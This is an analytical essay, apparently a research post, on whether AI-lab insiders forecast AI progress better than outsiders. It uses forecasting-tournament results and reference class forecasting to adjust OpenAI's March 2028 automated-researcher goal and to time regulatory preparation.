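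If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had made the laboratory's research much faster, the accounts conflict. In that case the October finding deserves more weight, because it comes from a formal risk assessment, while the interview also served to promote new products. But the safety report may have been biased toward understating the speedup, since a finding that AI was greatly accelerating research could have put pressure on Google to add safeguards.

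Independent measures of AI capability can't show how much AI speeds up laboratory staff either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the past results of AI models and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But a new kind of model can speed up progress even if people invented it without help from AI. To isolate AI's contribution, a laboratory would have to estimate how fast the same staff, with the same computing power, would have progressed without AI.

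## Do outside forecasters do better than insiders?

OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before it released the model in March 2023. During those months its staff knew roughly what the next generation of AI could do, while everyone else had to guess. If such early knowledge matters much, laboratory staff should forecast AI progress better than outsiders.

### What inside information is worth

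In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated the size of this advantage. He guessed that the information he would get from working at a leading AI company would be as useful as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. The company employees he asked gave a similar median estimate.

He thinks the advantage is small because employees mostly learn their own company's secrets and wait for news about other companies. Companies also keep some projects secret from their own staff. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing, and even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders can be surprised too. The reaction to ChatGPT astonished people who had built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3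 was much better than most people at American laboratories had expected.

Labs kept some advances secret for longer. OpenAI had an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. An outsider forecasting in early 2024 would therefore have missed the method behind much of the progress that followed. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how best to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data before DeepMind published the answer.

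The figure of 2.5 months is a rough guess about one well-connected person. Shlegeris often talks to laboratory staff and hears rumours that a civil servant doesn't, so the civil servant would gain more from such a job. He was also judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe, not for predicting dates. In his view, the most valuable secrets concern how companies train their models to behave well, and these are of little help in predicting when AI will automate research.

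If Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months of foresight is even roughly right, inside information can't help much with a long forecast. OpenAI's goal of an AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when the company set it, and 2.5 months is 9% of that. Inside information should help more with short forecasts, but Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code apparently came true about eight months late, even at Anthropic. That delay is more than three times the advantage Shlegeris estimates.

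Insiders have a clear advantage in predicting what their own company will do, because they can assign the staff and, as with OpenAI's research intern, define the goal. That control helps much less in predicting when AI will acquire an ability that nobody has yet produced.

Shlegeris expects the information gap between insiders and outsiders to shrink at first, as competition forces companies to release models faster, and then perhaps to widen a great deal. If AI sped up one company's research so much that it pulled far ahead, the company would have less reason to release its best models, and the gossip might stop. The same head start would also cover more progress. If time horizons double every six months, an insider who can see 2.5 months ahead sees a horizon 1.3 times as long as today's. If they double every month, the insider sees one 5.7 times as long. Outsiders' forecasts could therefore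 become much worse when governments most need them.

### Selection and incentives

Laboratory staff may predict early dates because of who chooses to work at laboratories. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and more likely still to work on human-level AI. They would then predict early dates even if they learned nothing on the job.

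An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed engineers each name the year they expect research to be automated, and their answers are spread evenly from 2027 to 2046. The median date is the start of 2037. If 40% of those who name a year before 2032 take jobs at the laboratories, but only 10% of the others do, the laboratories will employ 100 people from the first group and 75 from the second. The median date among these employees will be in 2031, although nobody has reasoned badly or lied.

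In a collection of old predictions, researchers working on human-level AI typically named dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. This may be a selection effect, with optimists more likely to enter the field, but AI Impacts grants that expertise could also explain the difference, since those closest to the work may have known more. The two-decade gap can't be applied directly to today's forecasts, because most of the old predictions were for dates far in the future. A better test would be to ask people for a date before they join a laboratory and again a year later, because optimism that comes from selection would already be present in the first answer.

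In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue that insiders deserve less weight than other people, mainly because of their commercial incentives. They estimate that inside information is worth "at most a few months", close to Shlegeris's later figure, and consider that minor for a three-year forecast. They also think technical skill helps little, because most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations of trends, and business and social conditions matter at least as much as engineering.

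Their example is Ilya Sutskever. At OpenAI, which needed to raise money for ever larger models, he promoted the idea that making models larger would keep improving them. After founding a rival company with much less money, he said the age of scaling was over. The change suited his new interests, but this is weak evidence about his motives. News outlets had just reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all having trouble with their next models, and he may have changed his mind because of those problems.

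The argument about incentives is strongest for chief executives speaking in public and weaker for engineers answering surveys. It also can't show that outsiders are more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that someone collect every prediction prominent insiders had made about AI over ten years. Outsiders' predictions should be collected too, and researchers have already scored some of them.

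### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and biology, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to results that AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

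| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the logarithmic score, the experts beat the superforecasters by an average of 1.5 bits per question, which means they gave the actual results nearly three times as much probability. But these four results are correlated, as the laboratories' own forecasts are, so they provide less evidence than four independent results would.

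Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where they overestimated progress by more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

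The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in one field and less accurate in the other. We would expect this if people tend to enter fields they are hopeful about. When a field is moving fast, optimism can be mistaken for forecasting skill.

The typical participant, whether expert or superforecaster, also failed to beat a simple rule that extended each past trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such a rule does well on both. The result is therefore not strong evidence that extending trends works for forecasting AI.

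In a separate exercise from 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores. In the first year, both AI experts and superforecasters again guessed too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the AI experts were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters still underestimated the scores. People who work with the technology may learn faster from such mistakes, but two years of data aren't enough to establish that.

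### Forecasts for 2025

Outsiders did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed the predictions of its 421 participants, who were not a neutral sample. Almost three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
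|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

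The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, so the forecasters weren't consistently cautious. The Cybench forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

The FrontierMath forecasts show how inside news can move predictions from too low to too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. OpenAI's staff could have raised their forecasts before anyone else, but they might also have raised them too far. The essay's author admits that he did. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, partly because o3 had impressed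 him so much. OpenAI had measured the 25% itself, and Epoch AI's own tests later gave o3 no more than about 19%.

The largest miss was on revenue. Participants were also overconfident about it, since only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the actual figure, compared with 70% to 87% for the five tests. Part of the miss came from old data, because the organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion below the actual figure.

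Staff who knew their company's current sales could therefore have avoided about 40% of the error. To avoid the rest, they would have had to predict that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, which they couldn't have known from last month's sales.

Participants underestimated AI's commercial success but overestimated how much it would worry the public. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

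### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 it asked how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

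This apparent five-year error rests on a test of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader who commented on the results pointed out. The best earlier models had solved only one each, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts were clearly too pessimistic about 2026, but it is hard to say by how much.

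In spring 2026, AI again progressed faster than the panel forecast. Between 20 April and 11 May, participants predicted the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was a gain of 1.6 hours, out of the 1.9 that the median expert forecast implied for 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

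The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires the time horizon to double about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. That is another 1.2 doublings over three to four years, so each doubling would have to take at least four times as long once 2026 ended. The two medians may come from different people, but they suggest that the panel expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. Superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress than the experts in 2022, now predicted faster progress on this question, with AI reaching eight hours by 2028.

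Even forecasters who follow the trend closely have underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, described her mistake in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours at a 50% success rate, and the past trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. She predicted 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

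That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra paid more attention to the individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours, well above the top of the range she had given a month earlier.

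It may never be possible to score the new guess, because METR's tasks can't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours. Cotra also doubts that time horizons will remain a meaningful measure. A month-long software project can usually be split into smaller pieces, so an AI that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Someone would still have to divide the work well, and she estimates that planning a six-month project in enough detail to do so could take two months.

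### What laboratory employees predict

The forecasts of famous executives may not be typical of their employees. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 27 people from companies that develop or apply advanced AI. For most of the analysis, they combined these employees with 25 AI policy researchers into a group called "AI experts", so the results are only indirect evidence of what employees think.

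Participants estimated how likely each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 was to fit best. In the "rapid" description, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. The table also uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly US economic growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid |
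|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 16% | 62% | 5.3% |
| Economists | 14% | 61% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 55% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 59% | 4.5% |

The AI experts were barely more confident of rapid progress than the economists, and slightly less confident than the public. The groups differed more about what such progress would do to the economy. People also disagreed more within each group than between groups. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the answers for the slowest scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

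Company leaders have described much larger changes than the surveyed AI experts expected. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median expert expected 4.8% in 2030, and saw only a 10% chance of more than 8.3%. Amodei said "could", so he may not have thought this the most likely outcome either.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The survey took about eight hours, and fewer than one in fifty of the invited industry employees completed it. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants may have stayed too close to past figures, which the survey displayed prominently. The three descriptions also covered both thinking and robotics, so an employee who expected AI to run a laboratory's research by 2030 but household robots to remain clumsy might reasonably have avoided the "rapid" description. That employee could agree with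 OpenAI about March 2028 and still look moderate in the table.

### Test scores and automation dates

The outsiders' clearest mistakes were about AI's test scores and revenue. The insiders' missed dates, such as Amodei's for AI writing 90% of the code, were about how much of a company's work AI would take over. Outsiders can underestimate how fast scores and revenue will grow while insiders overestimate how fast AI will take over work, because a model may pass a test long before a company can do without the people whose work the test imitates.

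Some forecasters have underestimated AI's test results but still doubted the early automation dates. Greenblatt expected time horizons to grow more slowly than they did, yet he gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only a 6% chance. Cotra raised her forecast for software tasks at least fourfold in a month, but she did not change her 10% estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She thought research also needs judgement and creativity, in which AI still lagged behind human researchers.

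We can't use forecasters' accuracy on test scores to decide whose predictions about automation to believe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs about long-term dangers.

The two sides are decades apart on the longer-term question. LEAP asked its experts about AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it around 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The definitions differ, but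 not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The panel's recent underestimates are a reason to suspect that its date is too late, but they don't show that Anthropic's date is right.

Very few forecasts allow a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders. The employees, economists and superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' study answered the same questions about 2030, but most of the questions were about the economy. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI will provide an earlier test, but only of one company against one outsider, Greenblatt. If we read Anthropic's "we expect" as a 50% probability, Greenblatt will beat the company by 0.9 bits on the logarithmic score if the forecast fails and lose by 3.1 bits if it comes true.

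## How should an insider's forecast be adjusted before it is used?

A planner can correct a laboratory's date by the usual error of similar forecasts. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky, and Flyvbjerg developed it into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting, which the British government has required for major projects since 2003. The planner can't simply use outside forecasters' dates instead, because they have also made large mistakes.

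### Correcting a forecast with past projects

Flyvbjerg describes three steps in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The planner chooses a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and places the new project within that range. According to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), 20 to 30 past projects are enough to start with. The planner can then adjust for what is special about the new project, but only on objective evidence, because otherwise optimism can return.

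A tram line planned for Edinburgh in 2004 is an early example. Its promoter estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, giving about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup, which reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, used figures on past rail projects instead. Half of those had exceeded their budgets by no more than 40%, and four fifths by no more than 57%. Adding these percentages to the basic cost, the tram line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup saw little reason to add less, since the promoter hadn't done the advanced risk analysis that might have justified it.

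For roads, the corresponding increases were only 15% and 32%. Flyvbjerg recommends the lower figure of each pair for investors with many projects, who can pay for one overrun with savings elsewhere. An investor with a single project and no reserves should use the higher one.

Planners need the whole range of outcomes because an average can be misleading. *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business gives figures from a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, in which 18% of IT projects cost over 50% more than planned. Their average overrun was 447%, so they add about 80 percentage points (0.18 × 447) to the average for all IT projects. A manager who added 80% to every budget would ask for too much money for most projects and far too little for the worst ones.

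HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* lists increases for both time and cost estimates. The last column below shows the time increases applied to a 29-month plan, the length of OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher.

| Type of project | Usual increase | Increase if the team manages the risks well | 29 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard building, such as an office | 4% | 1% | 30 months |
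| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 20% | 1% | 35 months |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative rail | 25% | 3% | 36 months |
| Non-standard building, such as a specialist hospital | 39% | 2% | 40 months |
| Equipment, software and "leading edge" projects | 54% | 10% | 45 months |

The Treasury tells planners to increase their estimate by the usual amount, then reduce that increase only if someone independent has verified the evidence for doing so. In its example, a 28-month hospital project becomes 39 months. An experienced contractor, a proven design and a well-surveyed site reduce this only to about 36 months.

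OpenAI's plan fits best in the last row, which would move March 2028 to July 2029. Even that is probably too early, because the usual increases are average overruns for projects that already had an outline business case. The Treasury warns that plans at an earlier stage may need larger increases, and OpenAI hadn't yet defined its goal.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), which sets the current rules, states that British public bodies should measure their own past forecasting errors and use the generic percentages only if they have no such data. An AI laboratory could likewise measure the errors in its past internal schedules. The Department for Transport has published the curves behind the official increases for transport in its *TAG: optimism bias workbook*, but AI companies haven't published comparable records.

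### Has the method made forecasts better?

The best evidence comes from Britain's transport budgets. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 large British transport projects approved after the 2003 rule and completed before 2019. On average, they cost 5% more than planned, compared with 38% in an earlier study of British public projects. About 62% stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient half the time. In the United States, where planners didn't use the method, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budgets meant to be sufficient 70% of the time.

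These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit. The earlier British study covered public procurement in general, whereas the later projects were all in transport. Park also had to leave out cost increases during early planning and cancelled projects, which may have been the worst. The Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, so the results are not direct evidence that it improves forecasts of dates.

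The method also did little to show which projects would go wrong, because adding the same percentage to every rail budget can correct the average error but not the differences between projects. The British results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results, with several exceptions. In one study, the method beat two standard techniques only when the past projects were very similar to the new one. A long study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. One of the reviewed articles, itself a survey of the research, found no statistically validated experiments outside engineering. The method can also encourage manipulation, because promoters who know that officials will add 40% can submit a lower estimate.

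Reference class forecasting is therefore a reasonable way to correct a general tendency to forecast dates that are too early. The evidence doesn't justify treating the corrected dates as precise, least of all for AI research.

### An illustration: OpenAI's March 2028 researcher

The percentages in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method, and readers can replace them with their own.

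Counting from October 2025, a forecast of March 2028 moves to about September 2029 if the work takes 1.6 times as long as forecast, and to about January 2033 if it takes three times as long. The students' theses took 1.6 times as long as forecast, which is close to the Treasury's 54% overrun. FORTRAN and the National Ignition Facility took more than three times as long.

Some projects have no slip ratio because nobody finishes them. In Kahneman's story about the school curriculum, the expert recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up. Averaging the three dates would leave out this possibility, so the calculation needs a fourth outcome, "later or never".

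Suppose that 20% of comparable forecasts come true on time, another 30% within 1.6 times the forecast period, another 30% within 3 times that period, and the remaining 20% later or never. We then have to update these shares for what has happened since October 2025.

The first adjustment is for the time that has passed. If 2 of the 20 percentage points for an on-time result were for one before the end of 2026, they no longer apply. Dividing the remaining 18 points by the remaining total of 98 gives about 18%. The probability falls only slightly because almost nobody would have expected the automated researcher this soon.

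The second update accounts for OpenAI's announcement that it had finished the research intern on time. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each share by the probability that OpenAI would make this announcement if that outcome were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The fourth column reflects that OpenAI judged the result itself, so it would probably have announced success even if the researcher were years away.

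| When the researcher arrives | Share in October 2025 | After removing 2026 | Chance of the intern announcement | Updated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2028 | 20% | 18% | 90% | 24% |
| April 2028 to September 2029 | 30% | 31% | 80% | 35% |
| October 2029 to January 2033 | 30% | 31% | 60% | 26% |
| Later or never | 20% | 20% | 50% | 15% |

The announcement raises the chance of an on-time researcher from 18% to 24%. An independent test would have been more informative. If the intern had passed one, and the chances of passing were 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% in the four cases, the chance of an on-time researcher would be 39%.

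OpenAI also reported that high-level planning still made up only a minimal fraction of its agents' output. A full calculation would include this as evidence against an early date, though it is weak evidence because a good plan can be short. The past cases used for the starting shares must not include the intern's success, because that would count it twice.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study in which combining the reference class with evidence about the project produced a smaller error than using either alone, although the study used simulated decisions instead of real projects.

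To get a probability for each year, we spread the shares over time. Projects seldom finish far ahead of schedule, so we assume a third of the on-time share falls in 2027 and the rest in the first three months of 2028. Spreading the next two shares evenly gives the following results.

| Year | Chance that the researcher arrives in it |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% |
| 2028 | 33% |
| 2029 | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% |
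| 2031 | 8% |
| 2032 | 8% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 15% |

The median arrival date is May 2029. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, removing the probability assigned to on-time arrival moves the median to about February 2030. Even a careful forecaster's median moves later when a date passes, so one revision doesn't prove the original forecast was biased. The chance of "later or never" would rise only from 15% to 19%, so a missed date would be weak evidence that the project had failed.

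The results depend much more on how we define the researcher and which past projects we choose. For a researcher that works under supervision, we might use ordinary software products as the past projects and start with shares of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. For AI that runs a laboratory's research without people, we might use first-of-their-kind machines, including driverless cars and fusion reactors, and start with 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%. The same two updates then give these results.

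| Definition and class | By March 2028 | By September 2029 | By January 2033 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised researcher, software products | 44% | 81% | 93% | July 2028 |
| Undefined researcher, mixed class | 24% | 59% | 85% | May 2029 |
| Research without people, first-of-their-kind machines | 7% | 27% | 58% | March 2032 |

The chance for March 2028 varies by 37 percentage points between these rows, while the intern announcement changed it by 6. Anyone using OpenAI's date should therefore define "researcher" before studying the latest evidence.

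The last row gives a 17% chance that research will be done without people by the end of 2028. Greenblatt's estimate was just under 30%. His forecast covered the whole field, not only OpenAI, but the comparison suggests that fusion and driverless cars may be too pessimistic a reference class.

### Preparing for a date that will probably slip

A government can doubt OpenAI's date and still prepare for it. The decision depends on the cost of preparing and the harm that preparation would prevent, as well as on the probability. A simple rule is to prepare when

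p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the event happens by the date, L is the avoidable loss and C is the cost of preparing.

Suppose a regulator could spend £5 million on a team that can inspect a laboratory run largely by AI. If automated researchers arrive before the team is ready, the expected harm is £300 million. The team would have prevented a fifth of that, so L, the avoidable loss, is £60 million. If the regulator thinks OpenAI has a 20% chance of meeting its March 2028 date, the team's expected benefit is 0.2 × £60 million, or £12 million, which is more than twice its cost. The regulator should therefore have the team ready by March 2028, even though it thinks OpenAI will probably miss the date.

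People who disagree about p can often agree on what to do, because the team is worth its cost whenever p is above C/L, which is 5/60, or about 8%. *The Green Book 2026* calls such a break-even point a switching value and requires planners to calculate it for their preferred option. In the first two rows of the last table, the chance for March 2028 is well above 8%. In the last row it is 7%, just below the switching value, so only someone planning solely for research without people would wait, and only briefly.

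The rule also shows why adding time to a forecast can be dangerous. A railway planner adds time because passengers suffer if the line opens late, but a safety regulator has more to fear from AI that arrives earlier than planned. If the regulator used the Treasury's 54% to move the date to July 2029 and had its team ready only then, the team would have about a 55% chance of being too late, based on the mixed class. The regulator can use the same range of dates as the railway planner but needs to plan for the early end of it.

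If the possible loss, L, is large enough, the rule seems to justify any expense, however unlikely the loss. This is a problem for arguments about catastrophes. Planners should count only the loss that a measure would prevent, so the damage from a catastrophe shouldn't count in favor of an inspection team that couldn't stop it. They should also compare the measure with other uses of the same money.

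### When to start

Work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build must start 18 months before the earliest date it might be needed. For March 2028, that was September 2026. A team that starts in December 2026 will finish in June 2028, and based on the mixed class, there is about a 30% chance that the automated researcher will exist by the end of that month.

The schedule for building the safeguard is also an insider forecast. If the work overruns by the Treasury's 54%, it will take almost 28 months instead of 18, and the team will finish in spring 2029. The chance that the automated researcher arrives first is then nearly 50%. To allow for this overrun and still be ready by March 2028, the team would have had to start within about two months of OpenAI's announcement.

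The earliest date that matters is the point at which the chance that AI has already arrived exceeds the switching value. With a switching value of 8%, the three rows of the last table give July 2027, January 2028 and May 2028. These dates span about ten months, although the medians span almost four years. The exact months depend on the assumption that each share is spread evenly over its period, but people with very different expectations can still need to start at similar times. However, someone who sees only a 1% chance before 2030 would start much later.

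Planners should also compare starting now with starting six months later, which would move the finish from June to December 2028. The earlier start helps only if the researcher arrives between those months, and the chance of that is 12% in the mixed class. With the £60 million loss, starting now is therefore worth about £7 million more than waiting. Waiting would be better only if it saved more than that, for example by keeping the team from building tools for a system that OpenAI then redesigned.

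### Objections to the adjustment

Critics can object that automated research has no reference class. Nobody has built an AI that runs a laboratory, and statistics from tram projects don't capture surprises that no tram project has had. Cantarelli and colleagues report similar criticism from project researchers, who say that past data can measure known risks but not unknown ones.

Fusion planners face the same problem, since no fusion power plant exists. One group of researchers recommends comparing such plants with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. This is sensible for AI too, provided that planners try several classes of project and treat the differences between the results as part of the uncertainty. Narrowing a class makes its projects more comparable but leaves fewer of them. Planners who choose no class usually end up accepting the laboratory's date, which assumes a slip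 ratio of 1.

A stronger objection is that AI may speed up its own development, which compilers and tunnels couldn't do. A slip ratio of 1.6 gives a finish date of September 2029, 33 months after December 2026. If AI makes the remaining work 1.25 times as fast on average, the work will take about 26 months and finish in February 2029. To finish by March 2028, it would have to go about 2.2 times as fast.

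Redwood Research's rough estimates implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.2 in 2026. A factor of 2.2 therefore looks unlikely soon, though it is conceivable if AI's help grows quickly. OpenAI's forecast date may already assume some speedup, in which case adding more would count it twice.

Progress could speed up, which is a reason to widen the forecast's range of dates as well as shift it. A laboratory whose AI speeds up research could finish early, but it could also discover dangers sooner and slow down. Kahn reported that Pachocki wanted both mandatory safety rules and voluntary slowdowns, either of which could delay the automated researcher.

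The last objection is that acting early can do harm. A regulator may write rules for tools that laboratories soon abandon, and if automation doesn't arrive when expected, the public may take the next warning less seriously. Caution can also stop useful work. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects in which reference class forecasting would have prevented some losing projects but also rejected some that were worth building.

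These costs belong in C, and planners can often reduce them by acting in stages. A regulator can begin with a small inspection team and expand it only if AI passes an agreed test. In the *Transport Appraisal Review*, an expert panel advised the British government to ask what would have to be true for a project to be a bad decision. Hiring a small inspection team would be a bad decision if automated researchers arrived after 2033 and the inspectors had no other useful work. The inspectors would probably have other useful work, because laboratories already run agents that need inspecting. Building an expensive facility around one predicted system would be much riskier.

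### Advice for legislators, regulators and safety teams

**A legislator** usually has the longest lead time. If a law takes two years to write and bring into force, one started in January 2027 takes effect in January 2029. In the mixed class, there is a 41% chance that the researcher arrives before then. The legislator should therefore start now, and meanwhile give existing regulators the powers and money they need to deal with current systems.

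The law should tie its strictest duties to a milestone instead of a year. For example, a duty to keep human reviewers could begin when AI completes half of a set of month-long research projects without help. The duty would then start promptly even if AI reached the milestone earlier than forecast, say in 2027, and companies wouldn't pay for years of unnecessary reviews if it took until 2033. The law would also need a measure that companies can't easily manipulate, and a scheduled review in case the milestone turns out to be a poor one.

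**A regulator** can act faster under powers it already has, but must prepare for whichever laboratory automates its research first. Suppose OpenAI has a 24% chance by March 2028 and two competitors have 15% each. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.76 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 45%.

Laboratories use similar methods and chips, so their results are correlated. This means the true figure would be lower, but at least 24%. A regulator that plans only around OpenAI's date could therefore underestimate the chance by almost half.

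The regulator should repeat the calculation at least twice a year and write down in advance which results would make it hire more people or stop. Over time it can give more weight to direct evidence. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommends this as transport project teams learn to identify specific risks, but it keeps some general increase in the cost estimate because some risks remain unforeseen. An AI system's measured rate of unaided success on week-long research projects would deserve more weight than another announcement.

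A safety team inside a laboratory sees new models first, but Shlegeris estimated this advantage at only 2.5 months, and a large safeguard may take 18. The team should therefore use the early date to plan slow work, such as building secure systems for running agents. It can leave quicker work, such as tests for a particular model, until it knows what that model can do.

A safety team also has an option that outsiders lack, because its company decides when to use a new system. The team can ask managers to agree in advance to withhold a permission from agents, such as starting large training runs, until monitoring for it works. If the monitoring is late, the company then waits instead of running an unmonitored system. OpenAI accepted a similar delay when it restricted training in July 2026, but only after an incident had made the danger obvious. Managers may find the agreement harder to keep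 if a competitor is ahead and nothing has gone wrong yet, so the team should still try to finish the monitoring before anyone wants to grant the permission.

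## What would make laboratories' forecasts checkable?

Much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's March 2028 date comes from its wording. A planner has to guess what "researcher" means and how likely OpenAI thinks the date is. OpenAI could settle both points in a page that defines the term and gives a probability.

To make a forecast checkable, a laboratory would need to define a set of tasks, publish its probability of automating them by each of several dates, name a judge, fix a review date and promise to publish a correction if the forecast fails.

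### The March 2028 goal, rewritten

The table restates the goal that OpenAI repeated in September 2026 in a form that an outsider could score. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI would have to supply its own.

| Part | Checkable wording |
|---|---|
| Task set | "The system completes at least 25 of 50 research projects with no human help after the written brief. Each project took an experienced researcher about a month." |
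| Choice of tasks | "The judge draws the 50 at random from a secret pool of 200, after we have finished training the system." |
| Probabilities | "20% by 30 September 2027, 55% by 31 March 2028 and 75% by 31 March 2029. These figures allow for safety pauses and shortages of computing power." |
| Judge | "An outside organisation, named here, grades the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it." |
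| Review | "The judge tests our best system in the month before each date and publishes the result within 30 days." |
| Correction | "If a date passes without success, we say so where we published this forecast, and give the probability we had stated." |

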